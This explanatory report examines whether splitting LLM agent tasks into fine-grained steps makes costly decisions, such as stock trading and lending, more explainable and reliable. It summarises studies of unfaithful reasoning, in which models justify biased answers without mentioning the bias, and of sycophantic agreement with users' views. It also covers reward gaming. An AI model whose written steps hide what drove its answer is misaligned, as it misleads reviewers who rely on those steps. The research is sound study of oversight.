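# Splitting LLM Agent Tasks into Fine-Grained Steps: Explainability and Reliability When Errors Are Costly

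## The claim and its parts

Task decomposition means dividing a large job into smaller subtasks that a system handles separately. It is a common design for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to pursue a goal over several steps. Designers who favour it usually promise that people can see how the system reached a decision and that the decision will be right more often. These benefits would matter most where mistakes are expensive, as in lending, tax and investment.

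In *Toward Expert Investment Teams*, Miyazaki, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) argue for fine-grained tasks in stock trading. They say most trading agents receive little more than a role and a broad instruction, such as to analyse a company's financial statements. Vague instructions can lower the quality of the model's output. They also tend to leave only the final output visible, so nobody can interpret the reasoning behind it, which makes such systems hard to deploy in asset management, where firms have large sums at stake. Miyazaki and colleagues propose giving agents the concrete tasks that professional analysts carry out, and they expect this to improve both the results and the explanations.

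*Agents in the Wild* (Yang, Venkit and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for a data-mining conference, also claims that finance agents that split problems into subtasks produce better decisions and explanations than single-step prompting. The agents it describes also use market feeds and calculators, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain comes from the splitting.

### Models, agents and contexts

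A large language model is an AI model that learns to produce and transform language from a very large amount of text; ChatGPT runs on one. The prompt is the text that a person or program submits to the model. The context is everything the model takes as input when it produces an output: the prompt, any accompanying documents, and whatever the model has already written in the same exchange. The output can depend only on the context and what the model learned in training, so whoever divides a task among several contexts also decides what information each part of the system has.

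An agent is a language model that takes steps towards a goal, using information and often tools such as a search engine or an ordering service. Both the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* add that it does so with little or no human oversight. If nobody approves each step, a reviewer has to rely on whatever the agent wrote down along the way.

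*Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems* (Sypherd and Belle, 2024) uses the example of a meal assistant for someone who eats fish but no meat. The user has rice, beans and tomatoes and wants a suitable recipe, plus delivery of any missing ingredients. This task has two subtasks, finding a recipe and placing an order. A designer can split the first into collecting recipes with those ingredients and picking the one that best fits the user's taste. Granularity is the size of the subtasks. A fine-grained design has many small subtasks, while a coarse-grained design has a few large ones.

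In a multi-agent system, several agents interact. An orchestrator, which may be an ordinary program or another agent, typically assigns the subtasks and collects the results. In a handoff, one agent's output goes to the agent that does the next subtask. An intermediate output is what the system writes for a subtask before the final answer, such as a score out of 100 with a one-sentence explanation. It is inspectable if a person can read and check it.

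### Four meanings of "finer"

Researchers who study finer steps have changed at least four different things:

- More specific inputs and instructions for the same agent. Miyazaki and colleagues gave a stock-picking agent ready-made measures of price momentum in place of a year of raw daily prices.
- Subquestions answered in separate contexts. To find out whether two bands have the same number of members, a system can count each band's members in a context of its own and then compare, the kind of method that Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested.
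- Fewer subtasks per agent. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, kept the same five subtasks of a sales-tax decision throughout and shared them among anything from one worker to five.
- A written plan shown to a person. In the study by He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, people could see an agent's numbered steps for a job such as booking a flight before the agent carried them out.

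A designer can make any one of these changes without the others, and they do different things for a reader. Better inputs may not change the number of written outputs. Separate contexts limit what can influence each answer. Spreading subtasks over more agents adds handoffs but need not add records, since Santos required a record for every subtask no matter how many workers shared them. A plan lists steps before they happen, so it is not evidence of how they went. A good result for one kind of fineness is therefore weak evidence for another.

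Smaller steps are not always better. Sypherd and Belle, who think plans make an agent easier to interpret, also warn that putting several tasks into one prompt can raise a model's performance on all of them. They advise designers to find the right step size by experiment.

### From splitting to fewer costly errors

The argument that decomposition makes expensive decisions safer runs through five links:

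1. Splitting the task yields separate written outputs.
2. These outputs reflect what determined the decision.
3. A person can check them.
4. Checking leads to correction.
5. Costly errors become rarer.

Any part of the claim can fail while the others are sound. Suppose a bank's system checks an applicant's income, debts and payment history, then recommends granting or refusing a loan, and a loan officer reviews the file.

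The bank might write three fine-grained instructions, one for each topic, and the officer might still see only the word "refuse". If the agent had written down its three findings, they might have accurately reflected the decision and been easy to correct. More specific inputs are especially prone to this failure because they don't necessarily change what an agent writes. In the trading system of Miyazaki and colleagues, the agents write scores and reasons under both the detailed and the vague instructions.

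Suppose the system writes three clear and correct findings, but the agent that makes the recommendation also has the applicant's postcode in its context, and the postcode changes the result. The officer is ready to fix any mistake in the findings but finds none. Stated reasoning is faithful when it reflects what determined the answer, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models justified biased answers without mentioning the bias. An agent that never receives the postcode cannot use it, which is the main reason for answering subquestions in separate contexts. However, the step that combines the answers may well receive the whole file again.

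The finding on income could also be faithful and easy to read but wrong in a way the officer cannot detect. For example, it could cite two payslips and conclude that the income is stable, but omit that the contract ends next month. An experiment by the research organisation Ought (2020) shows how hard such gaps are to see. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Judges who had not read the review then each rated one step of the argument without seeing the other steps, and at least four judges rated each step.

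The method worked to a degree. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance, while the 49 full arguments allowed a correct verdict on 69 per cent. But the researchers chose the rule for combining the ratings after they had seen the data, and other rules gave much worse results because the judges disagreed widely about the same steps. Under a rule that the researchers used for closer analysis, the judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases they had overlooked that key evidence was missing. One claim was that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics and the reviewer's pleasure that the film was spreading, but nothing connected the two. The reviewer was pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history.

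Small steps are easier to read, but they can also hide information that is only clear from the whole document. In one case, quotations that called some activists "kids" and "brats" seemed to support a claim that they were high-school students. The rest of the review showed that they were older, and that one was a college graduate, but those hints were scattered through the text, and no short quotation could convey them to the judge.

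People may do better when they ask the questions themselves. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) cites studies by Xie and colleagues in which being able to ask a model subquestions helped people judge when it was correct. Calibrated trust is this ability to trust an output when it is right and distrust it when it is wrong.

Even if the officer notices the expiring contract, the bank may already have paid out the loan, or the screen may offer no way to send a finding back. Checking did lead to repair when Reppert and colleagues at Ought built a program to identify the placebo in a medical trial. The program first found the most relevant section of a paper, then drew the answer from it. When the answer was wrong, a developer looked at the intermediate outputs to see whether the program had picked the wrong section or misread the right one, and then reworked the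 part that had failed. On papers outside the development set, the final program was right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a simpler baseline. But unlike a loan officer handling a live application, the developers had the correct answers to compare with and could run the program as often as they liked.

Finally, the officer may correct dozens of slips in the debt totals that would not have changed any loan, while the expensive mistakes arise in the step that weighs the findings against each other. The recommendation can then be wrong even though every finding is right. Press and colleagues, whose work Reppert and colleagues summarise, found that language models of 2022 got the whole question wrong about 40 per cent of the time even when they had answered all the subquestions correctly. Adding a second agent to check the recommendation helps little if the two agents have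 correlated errors, meaning errors that tend to occur together, as they may when both agents run on the same model. Reliability, which is how often the whole task comes out right over repeated runs and varied cases, can improve while losses grow if the remaining errors fall on the largest loans.

### Where the idea came from

The claim comes partly from prompting methods meant to improve accuracy. Chain-of-thought prompting, which became popular in 2022, gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. It did poorly on problems harder than the examples in the prompt, so Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had the model first list easier subproblems and then solve them in order, adding each answer to the next prompt. For one word problem, the model produced the subproblem "How long does each trip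 take?", answered it (5 minutes), and used that to answer the original question. When asked to join the last letters of twelve words, a GPT-3 model succeeded 74.0 per cent of the time with this method, against 31.8 with chain of thought. Most of its remaining mistakes were letters dropped or added during the joining. To stop models from skipping steps, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, told the model to devise a plan and then carry it out. Average accuracy on six sets of arithmetic problems rose from 70.4 to 72.9 per cent. It rose to 76.7 when the prompt also told the model to extract the relevant numbers and calculate carefully, so more than half of the total gain came with these more specific instructions. Neither team aimed to test whether the written steps explained the answers, though Zhou and colleagues describe chain-of-thought prompting in passing as "fully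 interpretable".

The other origin is a proposal about how people should supervise AI. Ought's *Factored Cognition* asks the reader to imagine having 15 minutes to answer a question and 100 equally capable assistants, each of whom can call on 100 more. The project explored whether workers who each make a small contribution, without knowing the big picture, can together solve a hard problem. It grew out of the researcher Paul Christiano's approach to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) then compared two ways of supervising a system: adjusting it according to how good its results are, and judging whether each step is the right thing to do. On Ought's account, engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Ought preferred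 to supervise the process because results arrive too late to learn from when the task is a forecast over decades, and because a system that people reward for measured results may learn to game the measure. The approach requires subtasks that are meaningful on their own. Ought conceded that competition works against this, since tuning a whole system to a final score almost always improves the score and erodes the meaning of the parts. For example, MuZero, a program that plays Go and chess at expert level, has a component that looks like a model of the game world, but it need not represent anything a person could interpret because all the components were trained together to win.

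## A stock-picking system given detailed analyst tasks

Miyazaki and colleagues tested their proposal with a backtest, a simulation of how a trading rule would have done on past data. They built two versions of a team of seven agents, all running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Two of the analysts received the measures that professional analysts usually work with in the fine-grained version, and raw data in the coarse-grained version. Each version made simulated trades in shares of large Japanese companies over the 27 months from September 2023 to November 2025.

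### From company data to a trade

Once a month the team scores every company in the TOPIX 100, an index of Japan's largest listed companies. Four analyst agents work first. The technical agent judges recent movements in the share price, and the quantitative agent judges the figures in the company's accounts. These two agents each give the share a score from 0 to 100 and a one-sentence explanation. A score of 100 is a strong recommendation to buy, 50 is neutral, and 0 is a strong recommendation to bet against the share. The qualitative agent reads extracts from the company's official filings, and the news agent reads the month's headlines and article previews. Both give marks out of five with a short comment.

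A sector agent takes the four reports, compares the company's figures with its industry average, and writes a new score with a longer argument. Meanwhile, a macro agent rates the state of the economy from interest rates, inflation, employment and market indices. Finally, a portfolio manager agent reads the sector and macro reports and gives the share its final score.

The system buys the shares with the highest final scores and sells short the same number with the lowest. Selling short means selling a borrowed share and buying it back later, which makes money if the price falls. Because the two sides are equal in size, the effects of a market-wide rise or fall should largely cancel out, and the result should depend on the choice of shares. The system trades when the market opens on the first business day of the month.

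The record below follows the output formats in the published prompts, but the scores, the sentences, and the factory-machine maker it describes are invented.

| Agent | What it reads | What it writes (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Price indicators | 71. "Momentum over six months is strong, though the latest rise looks overheated." |
| Quantitative | Financial ratios | 44. "Margins are sound, but cash flow is shrinking and the shares are expensive." |
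| Qualitative | Extracts from filings | Business 4, risk 3, management 4. "Orders support the strategy. Dependence on one overseas customer is a new risk." |
| News | The month's headlines | Return outlook 3, risk outlook 2. "New plant announced. No profit warning." |
| Sector | The four reports and industry averages | 63. "Price strength and above-average margins outweigh the high valuation." |
| Macro | Economic indicators | Market 58, risk 50, economy 55, rates 45, inflation 48. "A stronger yen may weigh on exporters." |
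| Portfolio manager | The sector and macro reports | 59. "Mildly positive. The economy gives no reason to override the sector view." |

Suppose a score of 59 ranks the company 23rd out of 100. For a portfolio of 20 stocks, the system buys the top ten and shorts the bottom ten, so it would not trade this one. For a portfolio of 50, it buys the top 25, so it would buy this one.

A reviewer can see from the record that two analysts disagreed, 71 against 44, and that the sector agent chose 63, which is closer to the first. The reviewer can't tell why it chose 63 rather than 52, because the sector prompt lets the agent adjust the weight of each report to the circumstances without requiring it to record the weights.

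### What differed between the two versions

In both versions, the technical agent returns a score and a reason of about 50 Japanese characters. Only its input differs. The coarse-grained agent gets the past year's 252 daily closing prices. The fine-grained agent gets about fifteen numbers that a program has calculated from such prices. Some are price changes over periods between five days and twelve months. One is the distance between the current price and its 20-day average, measured in standard deviations. Others are indicators traders use to judge whether a price movement is speeding up or has gone too far. For example, the relative strength index compares the gains and losses of the last 14 days on a scale from 0 to 100.

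Both versions of this agent get the same standing instruction, which requires a score based on momentum, volatility and oscillators (indicators of whether a price has moved too far). The coarse-grained agent therefore has to estimate all three from a column of prices. Its reply may contain only the score and the reason, so it cannot write out its calculations first.

The quantitative agent's material differs in a similar way. The fine-grained version contains ratios such as profit margin, return on equity and debt relative to equity, while the coarse-grained version contains the items used to calculate them, such as sales, net income, total assets and cash. For the sector agent's industry comparison, the published prompts instead give the ratios to the coarse-grained version and the raw items to the fine-grained one, which looks like a labeling mistake. The sector agent's vocabulary supports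 this reading, since "ROE" (return on equity) and "margins" are typical of its fine-grained texts and "net income" and "operating profit" of its coarse-grained ones. The experiment changed the material of three agents and left the prompts of the other four unchanged.

Whether this counts as decomposition is debatable. Calculating momentum is a routine analyst task, and the fine-grained version splits it off and gives it to a program that does arithmetic reliably. But no agent answers an additional question, and both versions have the same number of agents, handoffs and written outputs. The experiment therefore mostly varied how well the inputs were prepared.

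The researchers come close to this view. They conclude that performance depends significantly on feature engineering, which means turning raw data into informative measures. They also acknowledge as a limitation that the better returns may not be "fundamentally attributable to fine-grained task decomposition itself". Instead, they suggest, agents higher up may adopt some words more readily than others, regardless of the quality of the analysis behind them.

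A cleaner test would give both versions the same prepared indicators. One technical agent would score the share once, and the other would judge momentum, volatility and overshooting separately and combine the three judgments. If the second agent did better, the improvement would be due to splitting the task.

Prepared inputs make the agents' reasoning easier to review. If the technical agent writes that a rise looks overheated, a reviewer can check whether the relative strength index it received is high. With 252 raw prices, the reviewer would have to calculate the index first. The performance advantage may be less durable. GPT-4o could not run calculations in this set-up, but an agent that can write and run its own code could derive the indicators from the raw prices. Miyazaki and colleagues expect their method to hold up with other strong models, but they tested only GPT-4o.

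### Returns by portfolio size

The measure of success is the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns. For the same average gain, steadier returns give a higher ratio. A portfolio that averages a 0.8 per cent monthly return, with a standard deviation of 3 per cent, has a monthly Sharpe ratio of about 0.27. Analysts usually convert this to a yearly figure by multiplying it by the square root of 12, which gives 0.92.

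Miyazaki and colleagues ran each version 50 times for every portfolio size. The table gives the median Sharpe ratios and the difference between the versions (fine-grained minus coarse-grained). The last two columns repeat the comparison with one analyst removed from both teams.

| Shares held | Fine-grained | Coarse-grained | Difference | Difference without technical agent | Difference without quantitative agent |
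|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.66 | −0.12 | +0.54 | +0.10 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 0.65 | +0.19 | −0.07 | +0.04 |
| 30 | 0.84 | 0.76 | +0.08 | −0.34 | +0.16 |
| 40 | 0.79 | 0.62 | +0.17 | −0.66 | +0.20 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.63 | +0.26 | −0.79 | +0.12 |

With the full team, the fine-grained version did better at every portfolio size except the smallest, where it did worse. Only the four gains were statistically significant. The researchers suggest that a portfolio of ten shares is too noisy.

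Without the technical agent, however, the fine-grained version did worse at four of the five portfolio sizes, and the gap reached −0.79 with 50 shares. The remaining differences between the versions are in the accounting data, so the traditional financial ratios seem to have worked less well than the raw items. Miyazaki and colleagues conclude that the technical agent is central to the advantage of fine-grained tasks. But the fine-grained version didn't have a strong advantage with the technical agent kept and the quantitative agent removed either. It was ahead by 0.04 to 0.20, and only the gain with 40 shares was significant.

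The fine-grained team's advantage is largest when neither team has a news agent, at about +1.0 for portfolios of 20 shares or more. Most of this gap comes from the coarse-grained team, whose ratio fell to around zero without the news, while the fine-grained team's improved a little. The researchers suggest this may be because a team with weak price signals relies more on the news.

In the fine-grained version, removing any one of the four agents other than the technical one (quantitative, qualitative, news or macro) raised the median ratio at every portfolio size. Without the quantitative agent, the ratio with 40 shares rose from 0.79 to about 1.27. The researchers infer that most individual agents may add noise or repeat what others contribute, and they warn against just adding more specialists.

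The coarse-grained team without its quantitative agent had median ratios between 0.90 and 1.09, depending on portfolio size, which were higher than the complete fine-grained team's at all five sizes. In this backtest, dropping one analyst from the coarse-grained team helped more than refining the inputs of two. However, nobody could have known beforehand which analyst to drop, and choosing the best team after seeing the results would make the system look better than it is.

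Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, describe this kind of selection as a common weakness in the field. They reviewed 18 studies and found none that corrected its results for the number of configurations tried. Miyazaki and colleagues, whose study is not among the 18, report no separate period for developing their prompts, so readers cannot tell how much the same 27 months shaped the prompts.

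### Fifty runs of the same 27 months

The significance tests only account for variation between runs on the same months. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same agents can give a share a score of 60 in one run and 66 in the next. The fifty runs show how much the results vary for that reason. If a test finds that the fine-grained version did significantly better, that version would very probably do better in another set of runs on the same months.

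But every run covered the same 27 months of market history. If a handful of bank shares soared in 2024 and the fine-grained team happened to hold them in run after run, every run profited. Xu and colleagues make the general point that reruns do not create independent market histories, and that uncertainty about the market needs a separate method.

Such a method exists for the Sharpe ratio. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, showed that the ratio is an estimate with an error of its own and derived how large the error is. In the simplest case, where each month's return is independent of the others, *Optimal Dynamic Strategies on Gaussian Returns* (2019) gives his standard error as

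√((1 + SR²/2) / T)

where SR is the Sharpe ratio and T is the number of periods. The two have to match. If T counts months, SR must be a monthly ratio.

The ratios in the table are almost certainly yearly, although Miyazaki and colleagues define the ratio as the mean of the monthly returns divided by their standard deviation, which would make it monthly. They also give yearly figures for a mixture of six agent teams, made up of the full team and the five teams with one agent missing. The mixture earned 13.7 per cent a year before trading costs and 10.6 per cent after them, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.95 after costs. These figures imply a ratio of about 1.2 before costs. If the 0.90 in the table were monthly, it would correspond to about 3.1 a year, and a mixture of such teams could hardly have a ratio of only 1.2.

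The calculation for the best fine-grained result, 0.90 with 50 shares, then runs as follows:

1. Divide by the square root of 12 to get the monthly ratio: 0.90 / 3.46 = 0.26.
2. Put it into the formula with T = 27: √((1 + 0.26²/2) / 27) = 0.196.
3. Multiply by the square root of 12 to return to a yearly scale: 0.196 × 3.46 = 0.68.

Putting 0.90 directly into the formula with T = 27 gives 0.23, which makes the estimate look three times as precise as it is.

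A standard error of 0.68 means that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 2.2, so the data can't rule out that the strategy has no value. This range is also approximate. Lo found that multiplying a monthly ratio by the square root of 12 to get a yearly one is valid only under special conditions. When one month's return is related to the next, the yearly ratio can be badly off, and in his example the usual method overstated a hedge fund's ratio by as much as 65 per cent.

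The comparison between the two versions may be more precise than either ratio alone, because both teams traded in the same months and probably held many of the same shares, so part of the luck cancels out. How much cancels depends on how closely their monthly returns moved together, which the researchers do not report. By the same approximation, the largest difference in the full-team results, 0.26, would exceed two standard errors only if the two series of returns had a correlation of at least about 0.98. A correlation that high is possible, since the teams share four of their seven agents and most of their data, but it is doubtful because the results changed so much when a single agent was removed.

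The test is long by the standards of the field. Of the ten studies with real market prices whose test length Xu and colleagues could determine, eight had no continuous test of a year or more. Miyazaki and colleagues note that markets behave differently over longer periods and call for longer tests, which GPT-4o's training data ruled out.

Trading costs reduced the mixture of teams' annual return of 13.7% by about 3 percentage points. The paper reports returns after costs only for this mixture, which was then combined with the TOPIX 100 index. The index alone had a Sharpe ratio of 1.68, far above the agents' 0.95, because Japanese shares rose strongly in this period. A portfolio split equally between the two reached 1.91 after costs. An investor may thus gain from adding the agents to an index fund even if the agents alone perform worse than the index. This result doesn't show whether fine-grained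 tasks work better than coarse-grained ones.

### Could the model have known the future?

A language model may have read in training what happened to the prices it is supposed to predict. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) defines look-ahead bias as the use, in a backtest, of information that did not exist at the simulated date. A model trained on 2024 newspapers could "predict" a 2023 share price from memory. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) cites a study called Profit Mirage, in which backtest profits vanished after the model's knowledge cutoff. It adds that such a drop cannot by itself separate leaked knowledge from skill, partly because the market changes at the same time.

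Miyazaki and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by testing only on months after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. They put the cutoff in August 2023 and started the test in September, but OpenAI's *GPT-4o* page lists the cutoff as 1 October 2023. The first of the 27 test months therefore falls before the official cutoff.

The damage is probably small. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured where several models' financial knowledge ends. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions about more than 2,000 dated facts, such as American inflation in a given month or the closing price of a large company's shares. They placed the end of a model's knowledge at the point where its accuracy fell below the midpoint between chance and its own score on facts from 2015 to 2020. For GPT-4o that point came after the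 first quarter of 2023, half a year before the official cutoff. On later facts the model was right about a third of the time, against 27 per cent for guessing. By this measure the whole test period lies beyond the model's knowledge. The estimate depends on the chosen accuracy threshold, and all the facts are American, so GPT-4o's knowledge of Japanese share prices might end earlier or later.

They also tested telling GPT-4o to answer as if on an earlier date, a safeguard that Miyazaki and colleagues did not rely on. With this instruction, the model claimed to already know an outcome 4 per cent of the time, down from 33 per cent, but it was right just as often. The instruction changed how the model described its answers but did not remove its knowledge of the outcomes.

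Information from the future can also enter through the data. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a news database with imprecise dates, which can let a later article influence an earlier decision. Miyazaki and colleagues say that they gave the agents only material available up to each decision, but they do not give the date of their list of TOPIX 100 companies. A list from 2025 would favour companies that had grown large by then, so the agents would have been choosing from known successes. Xu and colleagues found no backtest in their sample that reconstructed past membership. This flaw would affect both versions, so it would cast more doubt on the level of the returns than on the difference between the versions.

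### What the written reasons show

To look for the better explanations they expected, Miyazaki and colleagues analysed the agents' texts with two statistical methods.

The first finds the nouns that are most typical of each version. For the technical agent, these included "momentum", "volatility" and "short-term" in the fine-grained version, and "price", "trend" and "rise" in the coarse-grained version. The researchers call the first group more nuanced and say, correctly, that each group matches its prompt. The fine-grained prompt has headings for momentum and volatility, and the coarse-grained one has an instruction to analyse the price trend. An agent can repeat the words of its instructions whether it analyses the share well or badly.

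In the fine-grained version, "momentum" is also typical of the sector agent and the portfolio manager, while in the coarse-grained version both favour "trend" and "EPS" (earnings per share). The researchers take this as evidence that these higher-level agents partly base their decisions on the lower-level agents' reports. The accounting words could also come from the accounting data that the sector agent receives for the industry comparison. But it receives no price indicators, so "momentum" very likely came from the technical agent's report.

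The second method converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures how similar two lists are. A value of 1 means the lists, treated as vectors, point in exactly the same direction. The similarity between the technical agent's texts and the sector agent's was 0.419 in the fine-grained version and 0.397 in the coarse-grained one. The two versions differed by 0.006 or less for the other three analysts. The values hardly varied from run to run, so the increase of 0.022 is real. It is also small, and the researchers give no way to convert it into how much more of the technical analysis reached the sector agent.

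Similar wording doesn't show that the analysis affected the score. A sector agent could mention strong momentum in its argument and still base its score on the profit margin. Faithfulness tests address this by altering the reasoning to see whether the answer changes. Removing the technical agent is closer to such a test than comparing texts, and the large effect on returns indicates that the agent's reports did influence the choice of shares. But that result applies to the system as a whole and doesn't show what determined a particular company's score in a given month.

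Above all, nobody read the outputs to judge or correct a decision. The study did not measure whether an investment analyst would understand the fine-grained reasons better, spot a wrong score sooner, or act on it. *FundaPod* (2026), which proposes a research system whose views an investment team can challenge and revise, counts this study among those that still aim mainly at trading performance. The coarse-grained version is also a poor proxy for the opaque systems that worried the researchers, because it produces the same kinds of scores and sentences as the fine-grained version.

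### Decisions that change along the way

A trail of intermediate scores is most useful if the decision builds up gradually, so that the early steps already point towards the result. Li, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026) found in *TRUSTTRADE* that trading agents often don't reach decisions this way. In a simulation of the first quarter of 2024, 19 students and academics at Harvard traded shares in Apple, Alphabet and Nvidia. On each simulated day they saw the price history, then company fundamentals, technical indicators, news and social media opinions, and chose to buy, sell or hold after each stage. Language-model traders made decisions about the same shares in a similar sequence of stages.

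The people's early choices mostly agreed with their final ones, while the agents' intermediate decisions often differed sharply from the final action until the last stage, when they abruptly agreed. A reviewer may therefore see three analysts recommend buying before the system decides to sell, and the explanation, if there is one, is only in the last step. Agreement doesn't prove quality, because a person who formed an opinion from the price chart and ignored everything afterwards would also look perfectly consistent.

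Like Miyazaki and colleagues, Li and colleagues found that adding data sources can make a trading system perform worse. Analyst agents that used only market data earned 33.1 per cent over the quarter, and their largest loss from a peak was 9.1 per cent. When the researchers added fundamentals, news and social media, returns fell and losses from a peak grew. They also tried adding a risk-management agent, which brought no consistent benefit, and dropped it from later experiments.

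Two of their remedies made the intermediate decisions steadier. In the first, several different models wrote reports on the same information, and only the claims on which they agreed were kept. This raised the average return from roughly 10 to 26 per cent, but the largest loss from a peak also grew, from about 3 to 8 per cent. The researchers concede that such a filter can throw out a correct minority view. The second remedy supplied price trends and indicators that a program computes by fixed rules, much like the inputs of the fine-grained technical agent. With these, the agents' intermediate choices matched their final ones even better than the people's did, though the average return rose by only about one percentage point. This gives some independent support to the idea that prepared indicators make a trading agent more predictable, but the evidence covers only three large technology companies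 in one quarter. The researchers also ran a seven-week live test with the same three shares in early 2026.

A mistake in one step can also spread to the next. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) found in a one-month backtest that small disturbances to a single component can spread through an agent's decisions and lead to extreme bets and large losses. In the Japanese team, the portfolio manager reads only the sector and macro reports. If the technical agent misjudges a price movement and the sector agent accepts its score, the portfolio manager sees nothing that contradicts it. A person could still find the wrong score in the record, but only if they thought to look there and could tell which step was at fault.

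## Questions split into subquestions

The agents in the Japanese trading system wrote readable scores and reasons, but nobody tested whether those reasons had determined the trades. Radhakrishnan and colleagues, nearly all at the AI company Anthropic, had already run such tests in 2023 on a simpler task, answering multiple-choice questions. They compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with two ways of splitting a question into subquestions, and measured how much the final answer depended on the written steps. They used one model throughout, which had the same base model as Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model.

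### Three ways to write out the steps

One of the questions was whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. The model had to choose between yes and no.

With chain of thought, the model reasons freely in one stretch of text and then chooses.

With chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes subquestions and answers them as it goes. It first answers when The Shins formed (1996), then when Paramore formed (2004), and then chooses "yes" as the final answer. All of this happens in one context, so the original question, the answer choices and the earlier answers are still available when the model works on the Paramore subquestion.

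Factored decomposition produces the same two question-and-answer pairs by another route:

1. The model reads the question and lists subquestions.
2. Each subquestion goes to a fresh context, which has general instructions and worked examples but nothing else about this question. The context that receives "When was the band Paramore formed?" contains no mention of The Shins or of the answer choices.
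3. The model gets the answers back and updates its list. If a later subquestion refers to an earlier answer, the model fills that answer in, and the completed subquestion goes to a fresh context too.
4. Once the model signals that it has enough information, it receives the original question again, together with the collected pairs, and chooses.

A reader could not tell the two decomposition records apart, since both consist of the same pairs.

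The researchers drew 300 questions from each of four existing datasets: yes-or-no questions that need several facts, questions with unstated intermediate steps, elementary science questions, and questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Every method got the same 14 worked examples, with the reasoning written in that method's format.

### Interfering with the reasoning

Nobody can directly compare a model's written reasoning with its true reasoning, so Radhakrishnan and colleagues adapted three tests from earlier work, in which they changed something and checked how this affected the model's answer.

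They first truncated the written reasoning after each step and had the model answer from what was left. If a model reaches its final answer after one step out of five, the other four probably contributed little. The truncation score in the table below is higher when the model needs more of its reasoning to reach the same answer.

In the mistake test, the same model, working in a separate context, rewrote one step to include an error, such as a claim that Paramore formed in 1994. The model then continued the reasoning from the altered step and answered the question. If the answer depends on the steps, it should often change. The researchers ran this test at three random points in each piece of reasoning.

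The last test changed the question instead of the reasoning. The user added that they thought a certain option, always a wrong one, was correct, but that they were curious what the model thought. The researchers never saw the written reasoning mention this remark in the samples they examined, so any loss of accuracy points to an influence that the steps left out.

| | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
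|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation score | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to a suggested wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |
| Accuracy left after that loss (by subtraction) | 64.7% | 56.5% | 72.6% |

The model scored 79.7 per cent when it was given worked examples and answered immediately, without reasoning. Factored decomposition added only about two points, and on the elementary science questions it scored lower than answering immediately (85.7 per cent against 88.0).

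### Listing steps and isolating them

Writing out subquestions did not protect the model from the user's remark. Chain-of-thought decomposition lost 29.1 points, more than free reasoning and more than answering without reasoning, which lost 16.6. Its tidy list of subquestions and answers would have looked trustworthy to a reviewer, but nothing in it would have revealed the remark's influence.

Isolation helped a great deal, because the user's remark never reached the contexts that answered the subquestions. The remaining loss probably arises in the two steps where the model still sees the whole question, listing the subquestions and making the final choice. The researchers point out that the model can ignore subanswers that do not fit its bias when making the final choice.

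Factored decomposition is about four points less accurate than chain of thought on questions without misleading suggestions, so which method is more accurate overall depends on how often such suggestions appear. If a share *p* of questions contains one, chain of thought gets 86.0 − 21.3*p* per cent right and factored decomposition 81.8 − 9.2*p*. The two are equal when *p* is about 0.35, so on these questions factored decomposition is more accurate only if more than about a third of them contain a misleading suggestion. A bank that wants to keep irrelevant information out of its decisions may choose factored decomposition at a much lower share, even if that reduces average accuracy.

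The evidence for isolation comes from this one kind of bias. In a second bias test, the correct answer to every worked example was option A, which might bias a model toward choosing A. The effect was fairly small for all three methods. Chain of thought lost 1.2 points, chain-of-thought decomposition lost 2.8, and factored decomposition gained 2.1, which the researchers attributed to noise.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also tested questions in which users introduced themselves as holding a view on politics, philosophy or language technology before asking about it. A model that ignored the user's view would disagree with it about half the time. The model disagreed in 4.7 per cent of cases with chain of thought and in 14.7 per cent with factored decomposition. Radhakrishnan and colleagues do not count this as a success. The model's reasoning openly considered the user's views and tried to match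 them, so it accurately showed the sycophancy. Factored decomposition probably did better only because the model left the user's views out of its subquestions.

Isolation removes information whether or not it matters. In the earlier loan example, it would keep the postcode out of the income check, but it would also keep out the end date of the employment contract if the model failed to pass it on. The researchers saw some failures of this sort, in which the model wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the rest of the task, got no useful answer, and asked it again in the same form.

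### When a step is wrong

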